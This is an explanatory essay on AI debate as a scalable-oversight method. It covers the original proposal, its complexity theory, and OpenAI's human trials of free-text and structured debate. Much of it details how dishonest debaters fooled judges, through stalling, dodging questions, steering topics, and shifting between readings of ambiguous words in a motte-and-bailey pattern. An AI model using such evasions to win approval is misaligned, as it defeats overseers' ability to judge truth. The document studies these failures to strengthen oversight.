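# AI debate in ordinary language: ambiguity, misleading argument and what they do to oversight

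## What is AI debate, and why is it meant to be held in ordinary language?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters, reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, the winner receives the reward. AI debate is easily confused with "multi-agent debate", a technique in which several models discuss a question to improve a shared answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by the judge, which multi-agent debate replaces with rounds of discussion and a majority vote.

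Debate is one method of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Developers need such methods because they train models by rewarding good outputs, which someone has to recognise. A program can do this for a sum or a piece of code by comparing numbers or running tests. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a harder case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Suppose the agent calculates statistics for hundreds of subpopulations and then writes up the most surprising one. The task description may not forbid this, and even an expert who reads the finished paper may not notice it. A reviewer who rewards the paper trains the agent to do it again.

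### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to find such flaws. In their game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads everything and decides who wins. The judge's instructions can be as loose as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering up the other's mistakes. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

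The rules do not require either debater to lie, and both may defend the same answer. But experimenters usually assign sides, because they want to know whether a debater can win by lying. They call the debater with the correct answer the honest debater and the one with a wrong answer the dishonest debater.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob is winning at this point because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer to that.

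This exchange deliberately leaves out much that could be said, such as Bali's beaches and the pleasant Alaskan summer, because all the possible arguments about the holiday form a tree too large to show anybody. A debate follows one branch of it. If both debaters are strong, each will have steered towards the branch that suits it best, so the result of one branch is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score. A debater who abandons the branch loses. If Alice had answered Bob's "Bali" with "Wait, Hawaii", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The debate stops when one side has nothing left that it expects to change the judge's mind. It continues even if the judge already feels sure, since the judge may feel sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

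The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. The claim has some intuitive support, because a liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. But it could fail if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, since Bob may have no short reply that changes the judge's mind.

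### The PSPACE result

The mathematical case for debate replaces the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

Used alone, H can answer only the questions that a fast program can solve, the class P. Now let one adviser supply evidence x for H to check. This extends its reach to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Add an opponent who may reply with any y, and the answer to question q is yes if

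∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if Alice has some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of H. When the number of rounds may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a Go game of limited length belongs to this class.

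Counting primes shows how a short exchange can cover so much work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count, and she answers 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The judge checks only that 15 and 11 add up to 26. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob disputes the second. Alice then has to split that count, and so on. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing by 7. Narrowing the dispute round by round to one subclaim is called recursion. The judge never counts the primes, which would be impossible if the range were large enough.

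The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a fixed procedure that makes no errors. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and listed these idealisations among its shortcomings. Later theorists have mostly worked on protocols for debaters with limited computing power, and have changed the assumptions about the judge much less. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, also describe a rule for questioning copies of an opponent that raises debate's theoretical reach to NEXP, a class believed to be larger than PSPACE. According to Li and colleagues, all theoretical work on debate up to theirs treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers each question with a single yes or no. They prove that their own protocol is about as efficient as any protocol can be under that assumption, and conclude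 that further progress requires dropping the assumption.

### Digits first, words later

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough for a useful test, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image, each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was an image classifier trained on random pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels revealed in a debate, even though the program arguing for a wrong digit chose half of them. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

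These figures depend on a rule that the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. A liar who doesn't have to commit to a particular lie is harder to beat. Commitment is easy to enforce with pictures, because a liar who has claimed to see an 8 cannot switch to claiming a 9.

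The experiment also set a pattern for later ones. Nobody had debaters that could outthink a human judge, so the researchers gave the debaters information the judge could not see. This information asymmetry stands in for superior ability. In the usual version with text, which the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge does not. The debaters can show the judge certified quotations from it, much as the digit debaters showed pixels. Debate needs some evidence the judge can trust, because arguing about the result of a coin toss, for example, is not useful if the judge will never see the coin.

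The paper's "eventual goal" was debate in natural language. According to both the paper and the blog post that accompanied it, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the work started with images because the language models of the day were not good enough. Debate needs natural language because it is meant for questions such as "Should we interview Eve?", one of the paper's examples, which no pixel can settle. People judge such questions with concepts that nobody has formalised, and a human judge needs the answer in words to weigh it.

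In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued against waiting for better models before studying debate. They saw the open question as whether people are good enough judges, which psychologists could study immediately by having human experts play the AI debaters. They expected debate to help judges above some threshold of ability reach answers beyond their own knowledge, and to reinforce the biases of judges below it, though they conceded that the threshold was only an intuition. For a meaningful test, they wanted questions with a known answer and a plausible wrong one, debaters who know more than the judge, and at least a few facts the judge can check. They also worried that human liars would give themselves away. If a judge asked both sides to list details for fifteen seconds, the liar would stumble, so the test would tell us little about a machine that invents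 details without effort.

Their informal trials at OpenAI soon ran into problems with language. In one, two debaters argued over whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, and the layperson judging the debate picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater didn't know this and so never corrected the mistake, which would have been easy to do. In a later debate the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. These are two anecdotes, on different questions, but the first shows a failure that could not have appeared with a classifier judging pixels.

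Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser, who may have been assigned the wrong answer, argues to the judge without an opponent. The judge can ask the adviser questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a model produces an answer and a person decides whether it looks good. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, having an opponent helped.

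### Debaters that can talk

The reason for using pictures, and much of the reason for using people, no longer applies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, argue policy questions with members of the public by text. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it no longer outperformed the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The study measured changes in opinion, not whether people came to believe something true, and no rival AI was there to object. Still, it shows that AI systems are fluent enough to argue in ordinary language, and it suggests that much of their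 persuasiveness comes from the quantity of information they provide.

Researchers now routinely run AI debates in free text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate a hundred questions about little-known science and technology, with three turns each of up to 100 words. They relied on the debaters being more capable than the judges and gave the debaters no hidden text. They also had to require each debater to argue in line with a general stance on the topic. Without this rule, they feared, models trained to be truthful would exploit the ambiguity of language and drift towards the same position in different words, leaving the judge nothing to decide.

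Debate is now also used to train language models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports using debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on mathematics. It cautions that a model judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when correctness is ambiguous.

### What the formal model needs from language

For the theory to carry over to such debates, every statement must have one meaning. "There are 11 primes from 50 to 99" is true or false before anyone challenges it, and Alice cannot defend it by reinterpreting "11". In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers support it. A paper might "support" an assumption by testing it or merely by making it, so Alice can count papers of both kinds and then argue as if all of them had tested it. The formal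 model cannot represent this move, because its oracle receives a question whose meaning is already settled. Technical vocabulary makes the problem worse. Irving and colleagues imagined a judge with no category theory who checks an inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints" from its logical form alone. That works if each term keeps the same meaning from line to line, but this judge cannot verify that.

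The judge's check must also depend only on content. An error-free H gives equivalent claims the same verdict however they are worded, but people respond to wording and length. Irving and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their own rules, under which a debater loses a point-by-point contest as soon as one of its points turns out to be flawed. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge is supposed to rule for Alice but may well still believe the moving one.

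Finally, the judge must be able to assess the last subclaim out of context. This is possible for "91 is prime", but not for "Expedited passport service only takes two weeks", because two weeks is soon enough for some departure dates and too late for others. Neither Alice nor Bob mentioned a date, and the judge in the holiday example assumes one without noticing. Barnes and colleagues, who ran debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, told judges to concentrate on the final round but also gave them the earlier rounds, because they might otherwise not know what the final claims meant. A judge who has to read back through the debate is again exposed to everything the debaters said in the earlier rounds.

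## How did dishonest debaters escape in the first free-text debates?

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, who called their team at OpenAI Reflection-Humans, began running debates in the second half of 2019. At first, the debaters had hardly any rules. The team wanted to know how a layperson can get honest answers from an expert. A layperson who pays a physicist according to how good each answer looks will end up paying for lazy and incorrect answers. The team expected the same problem with an AI system that had superhuman knowledge of physics, and hoped to train such systems with whatever rules kept human experts honest.

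### Physics puzzles and impatient judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs next to nothing. Both debaters understood the physics far better than the judge. The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge could not see, but they preferred physics because the judge would have to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as anyone judging a very capable AI system would.

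Suitable puzzles were hard to find. Smart, attentive judges had to get them wrong often, the debaters had to get them right reliably, and a single argument could not be enough to settle them. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show clearly what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. The team didn't notice until they were writing the dishonest arguments that several other questions were underspecified and that a different answer to each was quite reasonable.

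In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They would compare the workers' accuracy with how often judges were right before reading anything, and with a harder baseline, how often judges were right after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on a debate. Even with these judges, the debates didn't work reliably.

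The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. This target was quicker to check than a small difference between two averages, and the team soon concluded that free-text debate would not meet it.

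How far short it fell is unknown, because the write-up contains no accuracy table. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" and that they had done something closer to fiddling with the rules and watching what people did. The write-up is therefore good evidence that certain tactics exist and can fool careful judges, but not of how often they succeed.

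### Ways of not answering

When Alice miscounts the primes in the formal version of debate, she has to split whichever count Bob disputes, but nothing in a free-text debate forces her to. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater could often ignore a question or a request to focus on one part of the argument. The judge had trouble tracking which objections the debaters had dealt with, so an unanswered one could go unnoticed.

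A debater can also respond to a question without answering it. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater had just got the opponent to agree on one point, and then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. This was probably an awkward question, since an iceberg with an air bubble in it is an extreme case of uneven density. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. At the end of the same message, the dishonest debater asked the honest one to explain why two icebergs with different densities got the same answer.

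According to the team, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand to stall, and added the new question to gain control of the debate. Asking for clarification is often reasonable, so a judge who doesn't know the physics can't easily tell whether "the density varying" is really unclear. The honest debater is also in a difficult position, because answering both questions uses up most of a 350-character message, and refusing to answer them looks evasive.

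Barnes told Filan that the dishonest debater could also pretend that a criticism referred to something else, or reply that the real problem lay in the honest debater's argument. Because there were so many ways to escape, the debates often failed to narrow down to a disagreement. Instead, both sides repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point. This helps the dishonest debater, because the judge compares two strong points while the flaw lies elsewhere.

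The dishonest debater also often controlled the order of topics and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. Sometimes it also controlled how the debaters broke down the problem, and a bad framework can make true claims lead to a wrong answer. The team found that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it than when the roles were reversed.

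Filan asked whether these were simply limits of human reading comprehension, which a smarter judge would overcome. Barnes thought the problem was more fundamental. If you listen to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand at all, and each says the other has made a mistake, you can follow every sentence and still have no idea which alleged mistake to look into. The physicists do know, and better rules might make use of their knowledge.

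### A fixed sequence of moves

The team replaced the conversation with structured debate, in which the rules decide who may say what and when. They wanted both sides to write at the same time, to make a case of their own and to attack the other's case, so that nobody gained by going first or last. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had also pointed out that attacking an argument may be easier or harder than building one, a known issue in the competitive policy debates of American schools. A round of structured debate went as follows:

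1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. In the write-up's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are 8.
2. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument consisting of two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection at the top, has a limit of 250 characters.
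3. Both debaters then simultaneously object to parts of the other's argument, again within 250 characters. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together. Here the dishonest debater has claimed that there are 5 primes up to 10, and the honest debater objects that there are 4.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument. A debater who challenges an objection accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
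5. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

The last step is recursion, which continues until the debate reaches a maximum number of rounds or no challenged objections are left. The judge then decides whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it, and this decision settles the original question.

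Each step blocks one of the escapes that free-text debate allowed. A debater can't leave an objection unanswered, because the rules require them to concede or challenge it. Repeating their strongest point doesn't help once the round is about something else. The team had not decided who should pick the objection for the next round, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater pick. A format that works even then should also work with a fairer choice.

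The team was less sure what a judge should infer from a concession. If a debate ended because the debaters had conceded all the objections, the judge was told to assume that each objection would probably have held up and that there were no other obvious ones. The team was "pretty sure" that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that is more likely to succeed than that, however bad it is. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if doing so gives better odds of winning than conceding it. Suppose an honest debater would beat a bad objection 80% of the time but would win the debate 90% of the time after conceding it. The debater should concede, and the judge will wrongly conclude that the objection was probably sound.

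### Assuming that one debater is honest

The team also told the judge that exactly one debater was making true claims and trying to be as helpful as possible. This makes the judge's job much simpler. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can take it as true, and if there is compelling evidence that one of them lied or misled, that debater should lose. Catching a lie can be much easier than weighing two whole arguments about physics.

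In these experiments, the judge's assumption that one debater was honest was correct because the team had assigned the roles. There would be no such guarantee with two AI systems. Barnes and colleagues argued that the assumption can be useful even when it is false. If a judge who believes it prefers an honest debater to any dishonest strategy more than half the time, then honesty is the best strategy, and debaters who have learned to play optimally will be honest. The judge may decide badly when both debaters are lying, but this doesn't change the best strategy.

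The weakness of this argument is that AI debaters have to learn the best strategy first. Early in training, both will presumably say many false things, and a judge who expects one of them to be perfect has no good way to choose. The team acknowledged that such a judge might not reliably reward a debater for being less dishonest. If a model cuts its false claims from ten per debate to two but wins no more often, training does not reinforce the change.

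A reader who commented on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues was more hopeful. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the side that lies more will usually be caught first, so lying less is an advantage. But the reader noted that this depends on how strictly judges punish falsehoods about side issues. A debater who is about to lose on some point will start arguing that the point is irrelevant, which gives the judge another dispute to settle. I expect this to matter most early in training, when debaters make plenty of irrelevant mistakes to argue about.

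### Paying to choose the topic

*Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes how the rules developed over the following year. One change concerned who picks the topic of the next round. If a debater chosen at random picks it, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets to pick, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge understands. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

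Their solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to pick the next topic. After each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to do this. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater gives up the points and picks. If both are willing, one of them is selected at random. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake lies can do this several times, since exposing the mistake wins back more points than were given up. A dishonest debater facing an argument without mistakes loses points and finds nothing to expose. The scheme depends on the honest debater knowing where to look, so it fails for obfuscated arguments, where neither side can locate the flaw.

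The team also changed what the judge decides, because many claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. "The King of France is bald" is an example, since France has no king. In the later rules, the debaters give competing answers to a question and the judge picks the better one. An honest debater who is unsure can then say so, and can win by showing that the opponent's answer is overconfident.

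When debaters give probabilities, the scoring has to change, because if the reward is for winning, training will teach them to exaggerate. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. About 98 of every 100 such claims will turn out true, and each time the dishonest debater will win because the higher figure was closer to the outcome.

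Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Their rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that each debater gave to what happened. When the claim is true, the exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. When it is false, the exaggerator loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. Over a hundred such claims, the gains add up to about 2 and the losses to about 10.6, so exaggerating lowers the debater's total score.

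By August 2020 the team wanted outsiders to look for weaknesses in the rules. Barnes advertised for people who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy could win. They would face trained honest debaters in front of judges who had five minutes to assess the final round. The team wanted judges who read carefully but would still struggle with the physics, so it accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

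### Stricter rules and slippery words

Structured debate made the dishonest debater state claims, but those claims could still have more than one meaning. Barnes and colleagues tried formal styles of argument, commitments in advance and several kinds of recursion, and ran into ambiguity with all of them. When they pressed a dishonest debater to commit to a specific claim, the debater could often still interpret it in whatever way suited the argument at that moment.

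The format made this easier in some ways. It is very difficult to describe an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and recursion separates a claim from the surrounding argument that might have clarified it. Barnes told Filan that she had considered making debaters list at the start every claim they might later need. She gave up on this because the opponent can take the debate in too many directions for any list to be complete.

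Ambiguity in the puzzles themselves was easier to handle. The team appointed a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and told the debaters what a puzzle's wording meant without seeing the debate. But the debaters also introduced their own phrases as they argued, and nobody was responsible for defining those.

This problem arises even when counting primes. To defend the false claim that there are 5 primes up to 10, the dishonest debater can say that there are 3 up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5, since 7 is the only other prime in that range, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. A judge who sees only the final round, about the second count, may accept 5 and 7 without knowing that the first count already included 5.

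## How can an ambiguous claim defend a false answer?

The false count of five primes up to 10 comes from adding 3 primes between 0 and 5 to 2 between 5 and 10. The correct total is four. Which step of the argument fails depends on whether "between" includes the end points. If it does, both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, both counts are wrong.

| "Between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Does adding the counts give the primes up to 10? |
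|---|---|---|---|
| both end points | 3 (2, 3, 5) | 2 (5, 7) | No, the sum counts 5 twice |
| only the upper one | 3 (2, 3, 5) | 1 (7) | Yes, 4 |
| only the lower one | 2 (2, 3) | 2 (5, 7) | Yes, 4 |
| neither | 2 (2, 3) | 1 (7) | No, the sum leaves out 5 |

The argument holds only if some row has a 3, a 2 and a valid sum, and none does. But the debater never has to defend a whole row. If the opponent attacks the second count, the debater includes the end points and lists 5 and 7. If the opponent attacks the addition, the debater replies that each number obviously belongs to only one range, so the sum counts nothing twice. That reading makes one of the counts wrong, but the round is now about the addition.

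Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern. A debater wants to establish a false answer Y and makes an ambiguous claim X. On one reading, X1, the claim is true but does not support Y. On another reading, X2, the claim would support Y but is false. The argument goes:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore Y is true.

A debater claims to have meant X1 when challenged on step 1 and X2 when challenged on step 2. In the primes example, X is the pair of counts. Under X1, the ranges include their end points, so both counts are right but overlap. Under X2, each number belongs to only one range, so the counts can be added but one of them is wrong.

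The trick depends on the debater picking a reading after learning which step is under attack. If the debater had to choose earlier, the opponent would attack whichever step that reading makes false. Recursion adds to the advantage. The final round decides the whole debate, so a step that nobody challenged never comes up again.

### Equivocation and the motte and bailey

Equivocation, using one expression in two senses within an argument, is a very old and common fallacy. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) labelled 502 popular Reddit posts that contain faulty reasoning and found that false premises, equivocation and false analogies made up almost 80% of the labels. In one post, a man whose doctor told him that he and his wife are going to have a "sun" asks how to harness its energy.

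Equivocation is easier to expose in a finished text because the wording is fixed. A patient reader can substitute one sense of the word throughout, see which premise fails, and then do the same with the other sense. In a debate, the debater can answer a challenge by adding whatever explanation of the word is convenient.

*The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005), a polemic against postmodernist philosophy, describes a more closely related use of ambiguity. The simplest form is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another. One of his examples is that anything constructed could be constructed differently. This is trivially true of our beliefs and of what our words mean, but the exciting reading, that the facts are arbitrary too, is false.

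Shackel compares larger versions of this to a medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land protected only by a ditch or similar barrier, and the motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but easy to defend. People live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when attackers come, and go back when the attackers give up. Supporters of a motte and bailey doctrine similarly assert an exciting claim, retreat to a dull one under criticism, and return to the exciting one afterwards.

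Barnes and colleagues noticed that their problem is similar, with X2 as the bailey and X1 as the motte. But a debater has an easier time than Shackel's philosophers, who have to keep returning to the bailey because the exciting claim is the one they want people to believe. Their repeated retreats eventually reveal what they are doing. A debater may need to retreat only once, because successfully defending X1 in the last round wins the debate. A debater challenged on step 2 doesn't have to retreat at all, since nobody in that round is asking whether X2 is true.

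Shackel believed that diagnosing a motte and bailey doctrine was "invariably fatal" to it, because anyone familiar with the doctrine can then see the trick. He demonstrated this on Michel Foucault, who had defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition in one of Foucault's passages, which turned exciting claims about truth into ordinary remarks about institutions. In another passage, he numbered fourteen references to truth or something like it and noted which sense each one needed. This analysis takes several pages and a reader who knows the subject, whereas a debate judge has a few minutes and may never have met the concepts.

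Shackel also points out that redefining a word like "truth" is so blatant that the audience has to be prepared for it first, whereas ordinary equivocation exploits differences in meaning that already exist. The debaters' ambiguity is mostly of the ordinary kind. "Between" already has all the readings in the table, so people can use it ambiguously unintentionally.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

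The simplest remedy is for the honest debater to ask what the claim means. If they ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, either answer exposes the flaw. Barnes and colleagues agree that a claim with only two readings is not necessarily a problem. It becomes one when clarifying it, along with the other terms in the argument, takes more text than the judge can read. In their physics debates, even "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable readings, and whether a statement was correct could depend on which was meant. An answer to one question may also contain words that need clarifying. If at least two readings are left when the judge can read no more, the dishonest debater can still choose between them.

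The honest debater can instead point out the switch by saying, "You counted 5 in the first range, so you can't count it again in the second." This is easy to follow with primes, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations worked only some of the time in the physics debates. Recursion was supposed to spare the judge from comparing rounds, but to follow the explanation, the judge has to remember what the word meant in an earlier round, compare that with what it means now, and see that no single meaning works in both places.

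A rule that any ambiguous debater loses would also hurt honest debaters, because they have to explain the same difficult concepts in the same small space. The example debate by Barnes and colleagues shows this, although they don't remark on it. The honest debater objects that "there is only one prime that is between 5 and 10", which is true only if "between" leaves out 5, so the objection is as ambiguous as the dishonest claim. Under that rule, a dishonest debater could win by finding a second reading of almost any honest sentence.

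Breaking the argument into smaller pieces doesn't help either, because each piece loses the context that showed what it meant. "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10" is true if 5 is included, and causes a problem only when combined with a first range that ended at 5, because 5 can then be counted twice.

### States too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues also give a formal version of the problem, which explains why the basic form of debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. A computer can work out who would win a debate by trying every possible sequence of moves. It needs only about as much memory as one transcript, because it can erase each sequence before trying the next. Debate therefore can't settle problems that need much more memory than a transcript the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues argue that ambiguity is one way this limit appears in practice.

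Suppose a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state, the full contents of the computer's memory at a given moment, is longer than the whole debate. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in state C. To support this, the debater names the starting state A, a state B halfway through, and C at the end.

If B were short enough to write out, the honest debater could easily tell which half of the computation was wrong. Either A doesn't lead to B, and the first half is wrong, or it does, and the second half is wrong because B can't lead to C. Each round halves the dispute, as with the primes below 100, so a single step is left after n rounds, or 40 rounds for a computation of about a trillion steps.

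But B is too long to write out, so the debater has to describe it. If each character takes 8 bits, there are at most 2²⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of 250 characters. A state of 10,000 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ values, so if every state had such a description, each description would have to cover 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ states on average.

In the first round, the honest debater can still counter the dishonest claim. Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one halfway state follows from A and exactly one leads to C. Because the dishonest claim is false, these two states differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks the opponent for the value of that bit and then knows which half to attack.

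This stops working after two moves, when the debate is about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, midpoint and end are only described. Of the states that fit the midpoint description, exponentially many may follow from some state that fits the beginning, and exponentially many others may lead to some state that fits the end. If no midpoint state does both, the claim is false, but a few questions about single bits can no longer show where it fails. The dishonest debater defends the first half with one set of states and the second half with the other, just as the debater in the primes example switched between readings of "between".

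Smarter debaters would not solve this problem. The formal model already gives both sides unlimited computing power, so the honest debater knows every step of the real computation. But it doesn't know which of the many possible states the opponent means, and the opponent may not have settled on one. The team therefore turned to cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent that doesn't know which half is under attack.

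### Questions without a single right answer

The question about primes has a right answer, and only the argument is ambiguous. Other questions are themselves ambiguous, such as whether viruses are alive. Viruses carry genes and evolve, but they can't reproduce without a host cell. Two honest biologists can agree on all of this and still give different answers.

*Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a way to recognise such cases. It calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. Chalmers takes an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its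 right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

People often can't define their words this neatly, so Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word. If the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of the original one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. It is hard to find anything left to disagree about in the case of Pluto once the word "planet" is banned, but people arguing about a murder case can still disagree about what the accused did with the knife without using the word "murderer".

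This test separates the two kinds of ambiguity. If we ban "between", the debaters still disagree about whether there are four or five primes up to 10, so their dispute is real even though one side argues ambiguously. The two biologists no longer disagree once we ban "alive", so their dispute was only about the word.

For "What is X?" questions, Chalmers proposes replacing the disputed word with two numbered ones. Someone could define alive₁ as "carries genes and evolves" and alive₂ as "reproduces without a host", and then ask whether anyone still disagrees. The same method would expose the trick with "between". But it works best when both sides want to find out what they disagree about, and a dishonest debater benefits from keeping the word ambiguous.

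It would also be hard to remove verbal questions before a debate starts. Chalmers argues that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another, depending on what each pair already agrees on. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly factual. Sometimes the meaning of a word is what needs settling. For example, whether a killing legally counts as murder has serious consequences even if everybody agrees about what happened.

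Debaters can also agree on the wording of a claim while meaning different things by it. This is a problem for structured debate, where the judge assumes a claim is true if both debaters accept it. Suppose the honest debater accepts both prime counts, taking the ranges to include their end points, and challenges only the addition. The dishonest debater then reinterprets the ranges so that they don't overlap. The judge still believes that both sides agree on the counts, although the honest debater accepted them for different ranges.

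### Would it help to judge which answer is better?

Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, it seems right to declare it over. That is awkward in training, which needs a winner. Under Barnes and Christiano's later rule, the judge picks the better answer, so there is still a winner.

The rule works well for the question "Is the King of France bald?" "France has no king" is a better answer than either "yes" or "no", and the judge can see this without deciding whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. Similarly, when the question is whether viruses are alive, a debater who explains how they resemble living things and how they differ gives a better answer than one who just says "yes".

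However, one of the debaters has to be free to explain that the question is unclear. If the experimenters assign "yes" to one side and "no" to the other, neither can do this without weakening its own case. The judge also needs to know what the answer is for. Someone who asks whether viruses are alive because they want to know whether antibiotics will work needs a different answer from someone revising a biology syllabus. For some questions, explaining the ambiguity isn't enough. Someone asking whether they should interview Eve still has to decide after a debater has distinguished two senses of "should".

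Comparing answers also does nothing about ambiguity within an argument. If the question is how many primes there are between 5 and 10, the better answer is "one" if the range excludes 5 and "two" if it includes 5. The judge has to choose a reading before comparing the answers. Barnes and Christiano treated this as a separate problem and addressed it with cross-examination.

### How well do language models notice ambiguity?

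A language model acting as judge has to detect when a word has more than one meaning and take this into account. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested parts of this ability, but none had a model judge a debate in which a word changed meaning between rounds.

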